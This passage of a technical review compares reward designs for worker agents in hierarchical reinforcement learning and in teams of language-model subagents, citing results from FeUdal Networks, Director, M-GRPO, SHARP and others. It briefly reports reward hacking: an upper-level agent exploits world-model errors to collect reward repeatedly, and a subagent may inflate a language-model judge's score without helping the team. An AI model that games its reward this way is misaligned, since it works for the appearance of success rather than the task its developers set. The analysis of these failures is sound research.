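| Bipedal Soccer | 0.01 | Walk a two-legged robot to a ball and dribble it to a target |
| Single-Lane Highway | 0.02 | Control some of the cars on a road to reduce stop-and-go traffic |

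In Ant Gather, CHER reached a return of 4.10, against 3.04 without the shared objective. On the highway, it reached 4,546 against 3,852. It learned more slowly at first in both environments. Its results varied less between seeds in Ant Gather (±0.18 against ±0.54) but more on the highway (±431 against ±200).

In the maze, CHER did about as well as the ordinary hierarchy when the target was straight ahead, but it converged several hundred thousand steps sooner for harder targets. In the soccer task, it needed about half as many steps as HIRO. These results are good evidence that taking the worker's abilities into account can help a manager. But the worker earned only the goal reward in every version of the hierarchy, so the comparisons do not show whether adding the task reward would also have helped.

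The worker's goal return rose along with the task return in all tasks. In Ant Gather, Kreidieh and colleagues also varied λ. Small values raised the goal return without much effect on the task return. Moderate values slowed early learning but led to better final performance. Large values slowed learning further or stopped it, and did not raise the goal return much above its level at the best λ. Kreidieh and colleagues thought learning suffered because the worker's gradient became too strong a signal for the manager.

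The higher goal return does not necessarily mean that the worker became better at reaching any given subgoal, because the manager may also have been setting easier ones. This is part of how the method is meant to work, but it makes the goal return a poor measure of how well the worker follows subgoals when the manager is free to choose them.

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning by Reading Manuals* gives its manager a simpler incentive of the same kind. The manager receives a reward each time the worker reaches its assigned target and a penalty each time the worker misses. The manager also receives a reward or penalty for the whole sequence of targets, depending on whether the agent achieves the final goal.

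Either incentive could be combined with a worker that earns the task reward. The manager would then lose reward whenever the worker abandoned its subgoal for something that earned the worker more, and would learn to avoid subgoals the worker was unlikely to follow. The worker would abandon fewer subgoals, but the manager might stop setting some good ones because the worker could earn more by doing something else.

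### What researchers have measured

Few studies measure goal-following in workers that earn a mixed reward, and none appears to have tracked it while varying the mixing weight α. Vezhnevets and colleagues plotted their agents' final scores against α, but not how well the workers followed their goals. Kreidieh and colleagues plotted goal return against the weight in the manager's objective rather than the worker's.

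Marzi and colleagues analysed the goals in their graph-based system, where every level receives the task reward. For a trained walking body, they used t-SNE to reduce each goal to a single number and tracked it through an episode. The numbers for the left and right limbs rose and fell with the walking rhythm, and their curves crossed when the body took a step. The researchers took this as evidence that the goals were meaningful.

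The pattern is consistent with the limbs following their goals, but also with the goals having no effect on them. The system computes each goal partly from the current state of the limb that receives it, so the goals could follow the walking rhythm without causing it. Marzi and colleagues warned that this dependence could lead to degenerate solutions if the goal reward is poorly designed. Changing the goals during a walk and recording the limbs' movements would distinguish the two explanations.

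Director makes goals easier to inspect because it can turn them into images. Hafner and colleagues showed its manager setting a series of landmarks in a maze, and the simulated robot moving from one to the next. In the survival game Crafter, the goal images showed more wood and new tools in the player's inventory, and the worker went on to obtain them. Later in training, the maze manager set fewer intermediate goals because the worker could reach more distant ones. Readers can compare the goals in these images with what happened, but the episodes were selected and don't show how often the worker followed its goals. Hafner and colleagues evaluated the version whose worker also earned task reward by its task performance.

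Ahilan and Dayan measured goal-following more directly, though mostly in workers that did not earn the task reward. In their game with twelve landmarks, they tracked the listener's goal reward separately from how often the speaker named the right landmark, so they could tell whether a failure came from the speaker's choice or the listener's execution. The speaker eventually named the right landmark 100% of the time.

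Their coordination task comes closer to a mixed reward because the workers also received collision penalties. The workers covered more than twice as many targets as agents trained with MADDPG, the shared-reward method, and collided less than a quarter as often. The penalties evidently did not stop the workers from doing useful work for their manager. However, the number of targets covered measures task success, and it reflects goal-following only to the extent that the manager assigned the right landmarks.

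Collision penalties are also an easy test of whether a worker follows its subgoals, because it can usually avoid a collision with a small change of path and still reach its landmark, losing little goal return. With the full task reward, a worker can gain much more by abandoning a subgoal altogether. Mattes and colleagues remark that the lowest level of their system treated subgoals more as hints when task rewards were frequent. This suggests that it happens in practice, but the remark is an observation from one game, without a measure of how often the level departed from its subgoals.

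## What the experiments comparing the two choices found

FeUdal Networks and Director compare the two choices most directly. In both systems, a worker trained on the task reward and its manager's subgoals scored higher than one trained only on the subgoals. Most other experiments changed something besides the worker's reward, so their results apply to narrower questions. A higher score also doesn't show whether the manager contributed, because a worker trained on the task reward may be solving the task by itself.

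### FeUdal Networks with parts changed

Vezhnevets and colleagues compared their full system with four altered versions on Atari games.

| Version | Worker's reward | What differs in the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Task and goal | – |
| Goal-only | Goal | Nothing |
| "Non-feudal" | Task | It learns through the worker's gradients |
| Sampled goals | Task and goal | It learns by a standard method that treats goals as ordinary actions |
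| Absolute goals | Task and goal | Its goals are states to reach instead of directions |

The full system did best, and the goal-only version came second. The other three worked to some degree but scored significantly lower. Vezhnevets and colleagues concluded that the worker benefits from receiving the task reward.

The goal-only comparison is a fair test of that claim because only the worker's reward changes. Its main weakness is that the researchers plotted only the best five of 100 agents for each method. In the full system, α varied between agents, so picking the best five also picked values of α that suited each game. The goal-only version has no α to tune, so some of the gap may reflect tuning, though probably not all of it.

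The non-feudal version is harder to interpret because it removes the goal reward and also changes how the manager learns. Either change could have lowered the score.

In another set of runs, Vezhnevets and colleagues varied α, the weight on the worker's reward for following goals, between 0 and 1. They fixed the learning rate and the incentive for random exploration, and recorded scores after 200 million steps. The manager learns in its usual way even when α is near 0, so these runs separate the effect of the worker's goal reward from the effect of the manager's training. On *Gravitar* and *Amidar*, agents with a higher α clearly tended to score higher. On other games, the best α could be below 1.

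These runs are good evidence that the goal reward is worth keeping in at least two games. They do not establish the best balance between the two rewards, because α never went above 1. If scores on *Gravitar* were still rising at α = 1, the best weight could be anywhere above that, even high enough that the worker trains almost entirely on its goals.

### FeUdal Networks against a flat agent

To judge whether the hierarchy helped at all, Vezhnevets and colleagues trained a flat agent on the task reward. It used an LSTM, a standard network with memory, and had roughly as many parameters as the full system. On ten Atari games, the results were mixed:

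| Outcome | Games |
|---|---|
| FeUdal Networks better | *Ms. Pacman*, *Amidar*, *Gravitar*, *Enduro*, *Frostbite* |
| About equal | *Hero*, *Space Invaders* |
| Flat agent better | *Seaquest*, *Breakout*, *Alien* |

FeUdal Networks won some games by a large margin. On *Frostbite*, its best version scored about seven times as much as the other agents. On *Enduro*, a racing game in which the player must accelerate and steer for a long time before earning anything, every flat agent failed completely.

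The result was similar on *Montezuma's Revenge*, even though the researchers searched more widely for good settings for the flat agent. The flat agent took more than 300 million steps to reach 400 points, the score for solving the first room, and stayed there until about 900 million. FeUdal Networks solved the room in under 200 million steps and eventually scored up to 2,600. It also learned faster and finished with higher scores on four memory tasks in a 3D environment. In one of them, which required finding a hidden platform in a pool and returning to it from new starting points, the flat agent kept circling at about the same distance from the centre, apparently without using its memory.

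Hafner and colleagues nevertheless write that FeUdal Networks did not demonstrate clear benefits over its LSTM baseline. This is too harsh a description of the scores, but a more reasonable judgement about what caused them, because the two agents differed in more than the hierarchy. The manager had a memory network that updates a different part of itself at each step, and training traced the effects of decisions back over 400 steps, compared with 40 for the baseline.

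Vezhnevets and colleagues tested some of these explanations. Tracing back over 100 steps made the flat agent significantly worse, and giving it the manager's memory network generally did not help. The non-feudal version had the same network as the full system but performed much worse. Extra memory alone therefore does not explain the full system's better results.

The pattern across games also suggests that the goals mattered. A higher α, which puts more weight on the manager's goals, raised the score in *Amidar* and *Gravitar*. These are two of the three games in which a far-sighted manager gave FeUdal Networks a strong lead over every other agent. If the worker had been solving these games alone, a higher α should not have helped. But the goal reward could also have helped simply by encouraging the agent to keep moving in one direction and so explore more. Training with a manager that issued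 random directions would have shown how much the choice of direction mattered.

The comparison with option-critic, whose worker learns from the task reward alone, is less informative. After 200 million steps, FeUdal Networks scored about the same as option-critic on *Seaquest*, twice as high on *Ms. Pacman*, over three times as high on *Zaxxon* and more than 20 times as high on *Asterix*. However, Vezhnevets and colleagues took the option-critic scores from its original paper, where they were close to those of DQN, an older flat agent. Their own flat agent was already much stronger than DQN, so much of the difference may come from the learning algorithm.

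### Director with and without the task reward

Director's world model describes each moment with 1,024 numbers, and learns to predict how they will change after each action and what task reward will follow. The manager and worker train on 16-step sequences that this model generates. Each subgoal lasts eight steps, so a sequence contains two of the manager's decisions, and value estimates are used for the rewards that would come after it. The manager receives the task reward, plus a smaller bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

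In the mixed version of Director, the worker learns from the task reward as well as the manager's goals. Director divides the goal return and the task return each by its typical variation, then gives the goal return twice the weight. If goal returns typically vary by 4 and task returns by 100, a gain of 4 in the goal return counts twice as much as a gain of 100 in the task return. This scaling makes Director's weights easier to interpret than those in FeUdal Networks.

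Hafner and colleagues compared both versions with DreamerV2, a flat agent that also learns in a world model. They used the same settings for 55 Atari games, 20 tasks that require moving a simulated body using only camera images, the survival game Crafter, and tasks from DMLab, a set of first-person 3D environments.

The goal-only version learned successfully in many of these environments, and Hafner and colleagues found the task reward less important than they had expected. The goal-only version still performed worse than DreamerV2 overall, but adding the task reward eliminated the difference. The mixed version did better than DreamerV2 on some of the movement tasks and had a higher median score on Atari, measured relative to human players.

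Scores on the training task therefore favour giving the worker both rewards, as they did in FeUdal Networks. This agreement strengthens the finding somewhat, because the two systems differ in almost every other respect, including how they represent goals, how long a goal lasts, and whether the agent learns from real or imagined experience. In Manenti and Iannelli's small grid world, by contrast, the task reward only sped up learning.

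### Why matching a flat agent is weak evidence

Hafner and colleagues wanted the mixed version to do no worse than DreamerV2 on any task. This is a sensible check that the hierarchy does no harm, but it cannot show that the hierarchy helps. Director reuses DreamerV2's code and most of its settings, so a mixed version whose worker learned to ignore its subgoals would be almost the same agent as DreamerV2 and get almost the same scores.

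*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments* (2023) compares its own hierarchical agent with Director on two DMLab maze tasks. It points out that the version of Director that competes with the flat Dreamer agent is the one whose worker earns the task reward, and it reports the same final performance for that version and Dreamer. The final scores on those two tasks are therefore no evidence that the manager contributed anything.

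Much better evidence comes from tasks where flat agents fail. Hafner and colleagues built four mazes for a simulated ant that senses only its own joints and the view from a camera on its body. The ant earns a reward only while it is at the target, and an episode lasts 3,000 steps, or one minute of simulated time. DreamerV2 solved the smallest maze. Plan2Explore, a flat agent with a bonus for exploring, made some early progress there but often flipped the ant over. Neither learned anything useful in the larger mazes. Director, whose worker was rewarded only for reaching the manager's subgoals, learned to reach the target in all four.

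In a second set of tasks, the agent had to step on coloured pads in the right order and earned 10 points only after completing the whole sequence. DreamerV2 sometimes completed sequences of three pads but failed with more. Plan2Explore earned some reward with four pads, struggled with five and failed with six. Director found the correct order in every case.

These results show that a manager can make a large difference even when its worker gets no task reward. When Hafner and colleagues removed the manager's bonus for unfamiliar states, Director no longer learned the ant maze. Giving the bonus to the worker as well made things worse, because the ant's leg movements became too chaotic. These findings suggest that much of the hierarchy's value in the maze came from the manager exploring by choosing distant places to walk to, while the worker walked there steadily.

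Hafner and colleagues used the goal-only version for these tasks, so their results don't show whether the mixed version would have kept the advantage. It might have, since the task reward could not draw the worker away from its subgoals before its first success. After that, the worker would have an incentive to head straight for the target, which could help in a small maze but hurt in a large one.

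Withholding the task reward from the worker does not always make the manager set useful subgoals. In the Atari game *Pong*, Director's manager set a higher number on the score display as the goal, and the worker earned its goal reward by beating its opponent. Hafner and colleagues found that the manager often did this when a task was easy for the worker. The goal reward is then a version of the task reward, and the worker solves the game almost as a flat agent would. A good score from a goal-only worker is convincing evidence of a working hierarchy only if the subgoals break the task into parts.

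### HAAR against skills that stop learning

HAAR rewards its worker according to the manager's advantage, so the worker learns from the task reward indirectly. Li and colleagues compared it with SNN4HRL, which started from the same six pre-trained skills but froze them and trained only the manager. They averaged five runs on each of three tasks: an ant in a C-shaped maze, a swimmer in the same maze, and Ant Gather.

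HAAR learned faster and reached higher final performance on all three tasks. In the swimmer maze, it succeeded almost every time after fewer than 200 rounds of training. TRPO, a flat method, almost never succeeded in either maze, and in Ant Gather it mostly learned to stand still and avoid the penalty for falling over.

The frozen skills did better with the swimmer than with the ant. Li and colleagues explain that an ant with imperfect skills often trips, while the swimmer cannot. Part of the HAAR worker's improvement in the ant maze was therefore probably steadier walking, which further training on a goal reward could also have taught it. The experiment shows that the worker should keep learning on the new task, but not that a task-based reward is the best one to learn from, because the alternative was no further learning.

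Li and colleagues also tested HIRO and HAC, whose workers learn only from a goal reward. Both performed similarly to TRPO in the ant maze and did poorly even when the target was directly in front of the ant. But the agents had no access to their own coordinates, so these methods could not properly calculate the ant's distance from its subgoal. Their poor results therefore do not show how well withholding the task reward works when that distance can be measured.

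The transfer tests are more surprising. If learning from the task ties a worker to that task, HAAR's skills should have become less useful elsewhere. After training in the original maze, they had changed noticeably: one now turned the ant to the right, and another took it straight ahead. Li and colleagues then moved a trained system to a mirror image of the maze and to a spiral maze. They compared three starting points:

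- the trained manager and the trained worker
- the trained worker with a new manager
- a new manager with the original pre-trained skills

Transferring both levels gave the system a head start, and it learned very fast, especially in the spiral maze, where the route resembled the original one. Transferring only the worker also sped up learning significantly compared with starting from the general skills. A worker can therefore learn from the task reward and still be reusable, at least when the new task is similar and the worker cannot see the walls or the target. Li and colleagues caution that the original maze was simple enough for the manager to work out its location, so the transferred manager may have partly memorised the layout. They also did not transfer a worker trained on a goal reward, which might have done even better.

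### Hieros with one level and with several

Mattes and colleagues varied many parts of Hieros, but not the weights on its task, goal and novelty rewards, so they did not directly test the mixture. They did vary the number of levels from one to four on four Atari games. Since the lowest level always earns the task reward, the one-level version is close to the same worker without a manager, and comparing it with the versions that have more levels tests whether the manager helps.

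On *Breakout*, the one-level version did significantly better than the versions with two or more levels, and the subgoals partly explain why. The higher levels' subgoals specified only a higher score, and their target images did not show the ball. Because task rewards were rare, the lowest level (the worker) followed these subgoals fairly closely, but they gave it no indication of how to score. In *Krull*, where task rewards were frequent and the subgoals were more useful, the worker treated them more as hints and performed better.

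Hieros also predicted the ball's movement poorly, which probably lowered its *Breakout* score. But this doesn't easily explain why adding levels made the score worse, because the one-level version used the same kind of world model.

The full three-level system was tested against flat agents on a benchmark of 25 Atari games, with only about two hours of play allowed for each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100, its mean was 120 and its median 56, against 112 and 49 for the flat agent DreamerV3. The game-by-game scores are less one-sided. Hieros scored higher than DreamerV3 on 12 games and lower on 13:

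| Game | Hieros | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| *Frostbite* | 2,901 | 909 |
| *James Bond* | 939 | 445 |
| *Freeway* | 31 | 0 |
| *Pong* | 5 | 18 |
| *Breakout* | 10 | 31 |

Mattes and colleagues credit the hierarchy with much of the gain in games such as *Frostbite*, which has several levels of play, and *Freeway*, where the subgoals led the player across the road. But Hieros also has a different world model from DreamerV3, and each score is an average of only three runs. In *Freeway*, DreamerV3 scored 0, but a flat agent called IRIS scored 31, the same as Hieros, so solving the game did not require a hierarchy.

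### Teams that share a reward

In Ahilan and Dayan's experiments, workers rewarded for meeting their manager's subgoals did much better than agents that shared the task reward, which appears to contradict the results from FeUdal Networks and Director. The scores below are from the game in which a speaker directs listeners to coloured landmarks. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

| Listeners | Landmarks | Goal-rewarded listeners | Shared reward, MADDPG | Shared reward, DDPG |
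|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 |

The feudal agents learned with DDPG, in which each agent learns from its own observations and actions. The last column is therefore the closest match in learning algorithm, and the feudal agents beat it by a wide margin in every row. Unlike DDPG, MADDPG can use what all the agents see and do when estimating values during training. With this extra information, a shared reward was good enough for one listener and up to six landmarks. With three landmarks, MADDPG also reached its final performance sooner, after 24,000 episodes compared with 56,000 for the feudal agents.

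The feudal agents' lead grew with the number of listeners. One reason is that the shared reward is averaged over the team. With ten listeners, only a tenth of it depends on what any one listener does, and the rest is noise for that listener. A goal reward depends only on the listener's own distance from its landmark. This is a strong argument against a shared reward in large teams, but it does not apply to a system with one worker, whose actions produce the whole task reward.

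The feudal agents also benefited from fixed messages, repeated orders, and ten thousand episodes of practice for the listeners before the speaker began to learn. They still beat both alternatives without the practice. A cleaner test would keep all of these features but reward each listener based on its own distance from its true target, which would give it the task reward without the noise from its teammates.

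*Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes another way to avoid the noise, which is to reward each worker with its own sub-manager's advantage. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, improving each worker's return with this reward also improves the whole team's return. Li and colleagues proved a similar result for a single worker.

### Comparisons since 2024

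Newer experiments provide more evidence on whether a hierarchy helps than on which reward its worker should be trained on. *Predictive Reachability for Embodiment Selection in Mobile Manipulation Behaviors* (2024) adapts Director to a robot with an arm on a moving base. One experiment removed the manager and had the worker pursue the final goal directly. The worker learned less well without the manager, which indicates that nearby subgoals guided it better than a distant goal.

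The mixed version of Director lacks this kind of test. But the result depends on the manager having good information. The manager learned from a frequent reward for progress, based on demonstrations of the task. When the researchers replaced this reward with Director's exploration bonus, performance was poor. The flat worker also pursued a distant goal state, so the experiment does not include a comparison with a flat agent designed to learn from the task reward.

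Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott report a less favourable result in *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*. Their low-level agents earn a reward only for approaching goals set by the level above. They compared the hierarchy with a flat agent that had a similar world model on four simulated tasks, with three runs for each setting. The hierarchy matched the flat agent in two navigation tasks, was slightly worse with a two-jointed robot arm, and was clearly worse with HalfCheetah, a two-legged body that must run as fast as possible.

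The researchers trace much of the problem to the upper level, which learned to exploit errors in its own world model. In one navigation task, an episode should end as soon as the agent enters the target area and earns its reward. The upper-level agent found places at the edge of that area where its model predicted the reward but not the end of the episode. It then sent the real agent to hover there, because the model predicted that it would collect the reward repeatedly. Training the worker on the task reward as well would not correct the model, but it might lead the worker to enter the target area anyway.

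HalfCheetah is a more promising case for a mixed reward. The hierarchical agent learned movements for each leg but often failed to coordinate them, so forward and backward motions nearly cancelled out. Schiewer and colleagues suggest that a level that decides only every few steps is poorly suited to a task that needs precise timing. A worker also rewarded for running speed could learn the timing itself, and Hafner and colleagues expected the task reward to supply this kind of detail. Schiewer and colleagues did not test such a worker.

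## Rewarding language-model subagents for the team's result or for their own subtask

A language model can work as an agent by issuing commands, such as a web search, and reading the results. Developers now combine such agents into teams, in which an orchestrator (called a planner or main agent in some papers) splits a request into subtasks and writes an instruction for each one. Subagents, or executors, carry out the instructions and report back. The orchestrator is a manager and the subagents are its workers, so developers who train them by reinforcement learning face the same choice of whether to reward a worker for the team's result or for its own subtask.

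Suppose a user asks which of two bridges opened first. The orchestrator sends one subagent to find each opening date, then compares the dates. The task reward might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A subagent's goal reward would depend on whether it found the right date for its own bridge. HIRO calculates its goal reward as a distance, but no fixed formula can check every instruction written in ordinary language. Designers must score subtasks another way or do without a goal reward.

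Many of these systems use group-relative training, in which the system makes several attempts at the same request and scores each one. Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its score is above the group's average, and less likely if it is below. The usual method, GRPO, calculates

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If six of eight attempts at the bridge question succeed, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.58, and each failed one −1.73.

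### Shared, orchestrator and hybrid rewards

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) collects 84 papers, systems and benchmarks related to training teams of language-model agents. Ten of them use a shared reward, seven reward the orchestrator's decisions, and fifteen use a hybrid.

With a shared reward, every agent receives only the task reward for the whole attempt (a goal weight α of 0). Zhang associates this with diffuse credit and free-riding. If an attempt at the bridge question fails because one subagent misread a date, the subagent that found the other date correctly also gets −1.73. If an attempt succeeds, a subagent that contributed nothing gets the same 0.58 as the rest. Zhang expects credit to become less reliable as attempts get longer, because a single result then covers more decisions.

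Rewards for the orchestrator's decisions cover matters such as when to create a subagent and how to divide the work. Zhang's main example is Agent Swarm, a system from the company Moonshot that can run up to 100 subagents in its Kimi K2.5 version:

orchestrator's reward = task result + λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × finished subtasks

The second term rewards the orchestrator for saving time by running subtasks in parallel. Alone, it could encourage the orchestrator to create subagents that do nothing useful. The third term counters this by rewarding the orchestrator when its subagents finish, much as Kreidieh and colleagues gave their manager a share of the worker's goal return. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training the orchestrator learns from the task result alone. The formula applies only to the orchestrator and doesn't specify whether the subagents learn or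 what they would learn from.

A hybrid reward combines local rewards with a reward for the team's result. Zhang warns that the balance between these rewards can drift and that one can outweigh the others. All the work in Zhang's collection uses weights set by hand, and Zhang found no method that rebalances them automatically during training.

### Mixing the team's result with a judge's score

In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a main agent and a subagent to answer difficult questions by searching the web. Each agent was a separate copy of a 30-billion-parameter model. Their method, M-GRPO, scores the subagent partly on how well it carried out its subtask, as judged by another language model.

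| Agent | Valid format | Correct final answer | Judge's score for the subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 0.1 | 0.9 | – |
| Subagent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Output in an invalid format receives a reward of 0. If the judge's scores range from 0 to 1, a subagent that does its subtask perfectly in a failed attempt receives a reward of 0.6, while one that does its subtask badly in a successful attempt receives 0.5.

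The goal weight α is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, so departing from the instruction is worthwhile only if it improves the team's result a lot. Suppose a subagent drops its assigned search to follow a more promising lead, and this lowers the judge's score by 0.2. The departure increases the subagent's expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct final answer by more than 25 percentage points.

Hong and colleagues call this balance crucial. They argue that too much weight on the final answer makes the training signal noisy, because a subagent can do well and still lose reward when the main agent fails elsewhere. They also argue that too much weight on the judge's score lets the subagent raise that score in ways that don't help the team. Both arguments are plausible, but they did not test other weights or remove either term.

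The effective balance between the final answer, the judge's score and the format also changes from question to question, even though the weights are fixed. The system makes eight attempts at each question. Because the number of subtasks varies between attempts, the system duplicates or drops subagent records at random until every attempt has eight records. It then compares each of the 64 records with their average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the term for the final answer is the same in all 64 records and cancels out, so the subagent learns only from the judge's score and the format.

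Using one average also means comparing different subtasks. Suppose the judge typically gives 0.9 for an easy lookup and no more than 0.6 for a hard search. On a question where every attempt succeeds, even the best hard search could fall below the average, and training would then make the subagent's choices in that search less likely.

The researchers compared three arrangements on GAIA, XBench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA, which test web research and tool use. Training both the main agent and the subagent worked best, training only the main agent came second, and a single agent with the subagent's tools came last. They published these results as learning curves, without a table of scores. The comparison is good evidence for continuing to train the subagent, but it doesn't test different rewards for the subagent, which received the same mixture whenever it learned in this stage. The two-agent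 team also trained on twice as many processors as the single agent, which may explain part of its lead.

Unlike a distance formula, a language-model judge can drift along with the agent it scores. Zhang warns that when both come from the same family of models, this drift can leave the judge's score carrying little information. A rising goal reward might then mean only that the subagent has learned to write reports that the judge scores highly.

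### Rewarding a subagent for changing the answer

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, which tries to solve the problem of diffuse credit without judging subtasks. A single model plays both planner and worker, with a different prompt for each role. A worker's reward is

0.9 × team result + 0.9 × marginal credit + 0.1 × tool score

The tool score measures whether the worker's commands were valid. To calculate the marginal credit, the system hides the worker's contribution, checks whether the final answer would still be correct, and subtracts that result from the result with the worker included. The planner has the same three terms, but its marginal credit is based on the average of its workers' positive credits.

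| Effect of the worker's report | Team result | Marginal credit | Worker's reward before the tool score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns a wrong answer into a right one | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| None, and the answer is right | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| None, and the answer is wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turns a right answer into a wrong one | 0 | −1 | −0.9 |

Zhang classes SHARP as a hybrid of local and global reward, but its local part measures how much the subagent changed the team's result, whereas M-GRPO's measures how well the subagent did its subtask. Under SHARP, a worker gets no marginal credit for faithfully completing a useless subtask, but it gets full credit if it ignores its instruction and finds the missing fact. Apart from the small tool score, SHARP trains its workers on the task reward alone, which makes it similar to HAAR, where the worker is rewarded through the manager's advantage.

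One of the paper's examples shows how this can penalise faithful work. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781, and the planner told a subagent to identify the governor's party. The subagent reported that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that no formal parties existed at the time. The final answer repeated this, but the benchmark's reference answer was different. Without the report, the planner's reasoning leaned towards the Democratic-Republicans, a party that formed later. The paper labels the subagent harmful, meaning that its marginal credit was negative, even though it had followed its instruction and answered accurately.

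Marginal credit can also fail to reward useful work. Suppose two workers independently find the same essential fact. Hiding either report changes nothing, so both get a credit of 0. The full Shapley value, the method from game theory that SHARP approximates, covers every combination of workers and would give these two 0.5 each. SHARP's shared term reduces the problem, because both workers still earn 0.9 for the correct answer.

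The experiments trained an eight-billion-parameter model on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, and tested it on held-out MuSiQue questions and three other benchmarks. MATPO, the closest comparison, uses the same kind of planner and workers but gives them only a shared reward.

| Benchmark | SHARP | MATPO | Single agent with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 50.8 | 47.0 | 45.9 |
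| GAIA-text | 33.7 | 31.7 | 28.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 8.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| FRAMES | 37.3 | 37.1 | 30.2 |

A shared reward already works fairly well. Across the four benchmarks, an untrained planner and its workers averaged 26.3. MATPO, which trains with a shared reward, averaged 30.8, a gain of 4.5 points. SHARP, which adds marginal credit, averaged 32.6, only 1.8 points more than MATPO.

Removing marginal credit from both roles lowered the MuSiQue score from 50.8 to 47.0. Giving it only to the planner produced 47.6, and only to the workers, 48.0. The test set had 200 questions, so the full gain of 3.8 points amounts to seven or eight questions and is only slightly larger than the standard error of a single score, about 3.5 points. The improvement on all four benchmarks makes the overall result more convincing, but the apparent benefit of rewarding both roles together is less certain. The researchers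 did not test a version without the shared result.

Calculating marginal credit for every worker also roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. After training, about 13% of subagent calls were useful and 4% were harmful. In the remaining 83%, hiding the subagent's work did not change whether the answer was correct. So for most calls, the worker's reward was still the shared result plus a small tool score.

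### Rewarding each completed subgoal

*Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) uses a design closer to Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding. Its planner learns by imitating example subgoals, and only the executor learns by reinforcement learning, first from recorded attempts and then from new ones. The executor receives the current subgoal and its observations, but not the description of the whole task, so the design also hides information.

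They tested the system on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and on TextCraft, the crafting game that Lu and colleagues used for SCOPE. An ALFWorld task might be to examine a book under a desk lamp, with one subgoal to fetch the book and another to use the lamp. In both environments, the executor receives a reward of 1 when it completes its current subgoal and 0 otherwise. A program, rather than a language model, checks whether the subgoal is complete.

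Park and Kwon also keep the environment's original reward of 1 for completing the whole task. It is unclear from their description whether the executor learns from this reward too. This may make little difference, because the task reward normally arrives when the executor completes the last subgoal.

The table gives percentage success rates with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Tasks are familiar if they follow patterns from the training data and unfamiliar otherwise.

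| System | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi² | 57.9 | 56.4 | 35.6 |
| Multi² with an executor trained only by imitation | 49.6 | 42.4 | 22.5 |
| Glider, another planner and executor | 43.6 | 37.9 | 9.5 |
| Single agent with GRPO | 8.6 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

The second row is the most informative comparison because the planner learns by imitation in both versions. Reinforcement learning made the executor much better, especially on unfamiliar tasks. But the experiment does not compare rewards, and an executor trained on the task result might have improved as much or more. Glider is harder to compare because its planner and executor share the same trained parameters. When Park and Kwon made the two parts of their own system share parameters, its TextCraft score fell from 35.6% to 11.1%.

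In a third environment, ScienceWorld, the executor learned from the environment's own score for progress on the task. Multi² scored higher than Glider on familiar tasks (67.6% against 60.5%) but lower on unfamiliar ones (30.7% against 34.4%). These results don't show that task reward failed, because the environments differ in many other ways. Park and Kwon did not train the same executor on both kinds of reward in one environment.

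### One task reward with separate credit

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, kept the task reward as the only reward and divided the credit for it more carefully. At each turn, one model writes a decision to keep or change the current subgoal, the subgoal itself, and an action. HiPER calculates a separate advantage for each:

- The action's advantage compares the outcome with the return expected under the current subgoal.
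- The subgoal's advantage compares the outcome with the return expected before the model chose that subgoal.
- The advantage of switching depends on whether choosing a new subgoal has a higher expected return than continuing with the old one. Option-critic's rule for ending an option makes a similar comparison.

Suppose the agent must clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, and the expected return is its chance of success. That chance is 0.5 before the model chooses a subgoal, 0.6 after it chooses to find the cup, and 0.7 after it finds the cup. Ignoring discounting and later subgoals, the choice of subgoal gets a credit of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the first action under it gets 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. If the actions had gone badly and left the chance at 0.5, the subgoal would have got 0 and the first action −0.1, so poor execution counts against the actions more than against the plan.

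The last action under each subgoal also gets credit for the state it leaves behind. In the two-door example, this would give the worker a reason to leave by the far door. But the calculation doesn't account for whether an action served its subgoal, so an action that abandons the subgoal and improves the chance of success gets positive credit, as in any design where α is 0.

On ALFWorld, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with HiPER succeeded 97.4% of the time, against 90.8% for GiGPO, the best flat method in the comparison. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rates were 83.3% and 75.2%. Some of HiPER's advantage comes from making the model write out its subgoals. Peng and colleagues tested this with a smaller model on ALFWorld:

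| Method | Usual output format | HiPER's output format |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

PPO is the closest comparison for HiPER, which is built on it. The new format raised PPO's success rate by 13 points, and HiPER's credit assignment added another 14. HiPER leads GiGPO with the same format by only about 4 points, based on three runs of each method. These results favor dividing credit between planning and execution, but every method in the table learns from the task result, and none has a separate reward for completing subgoals.

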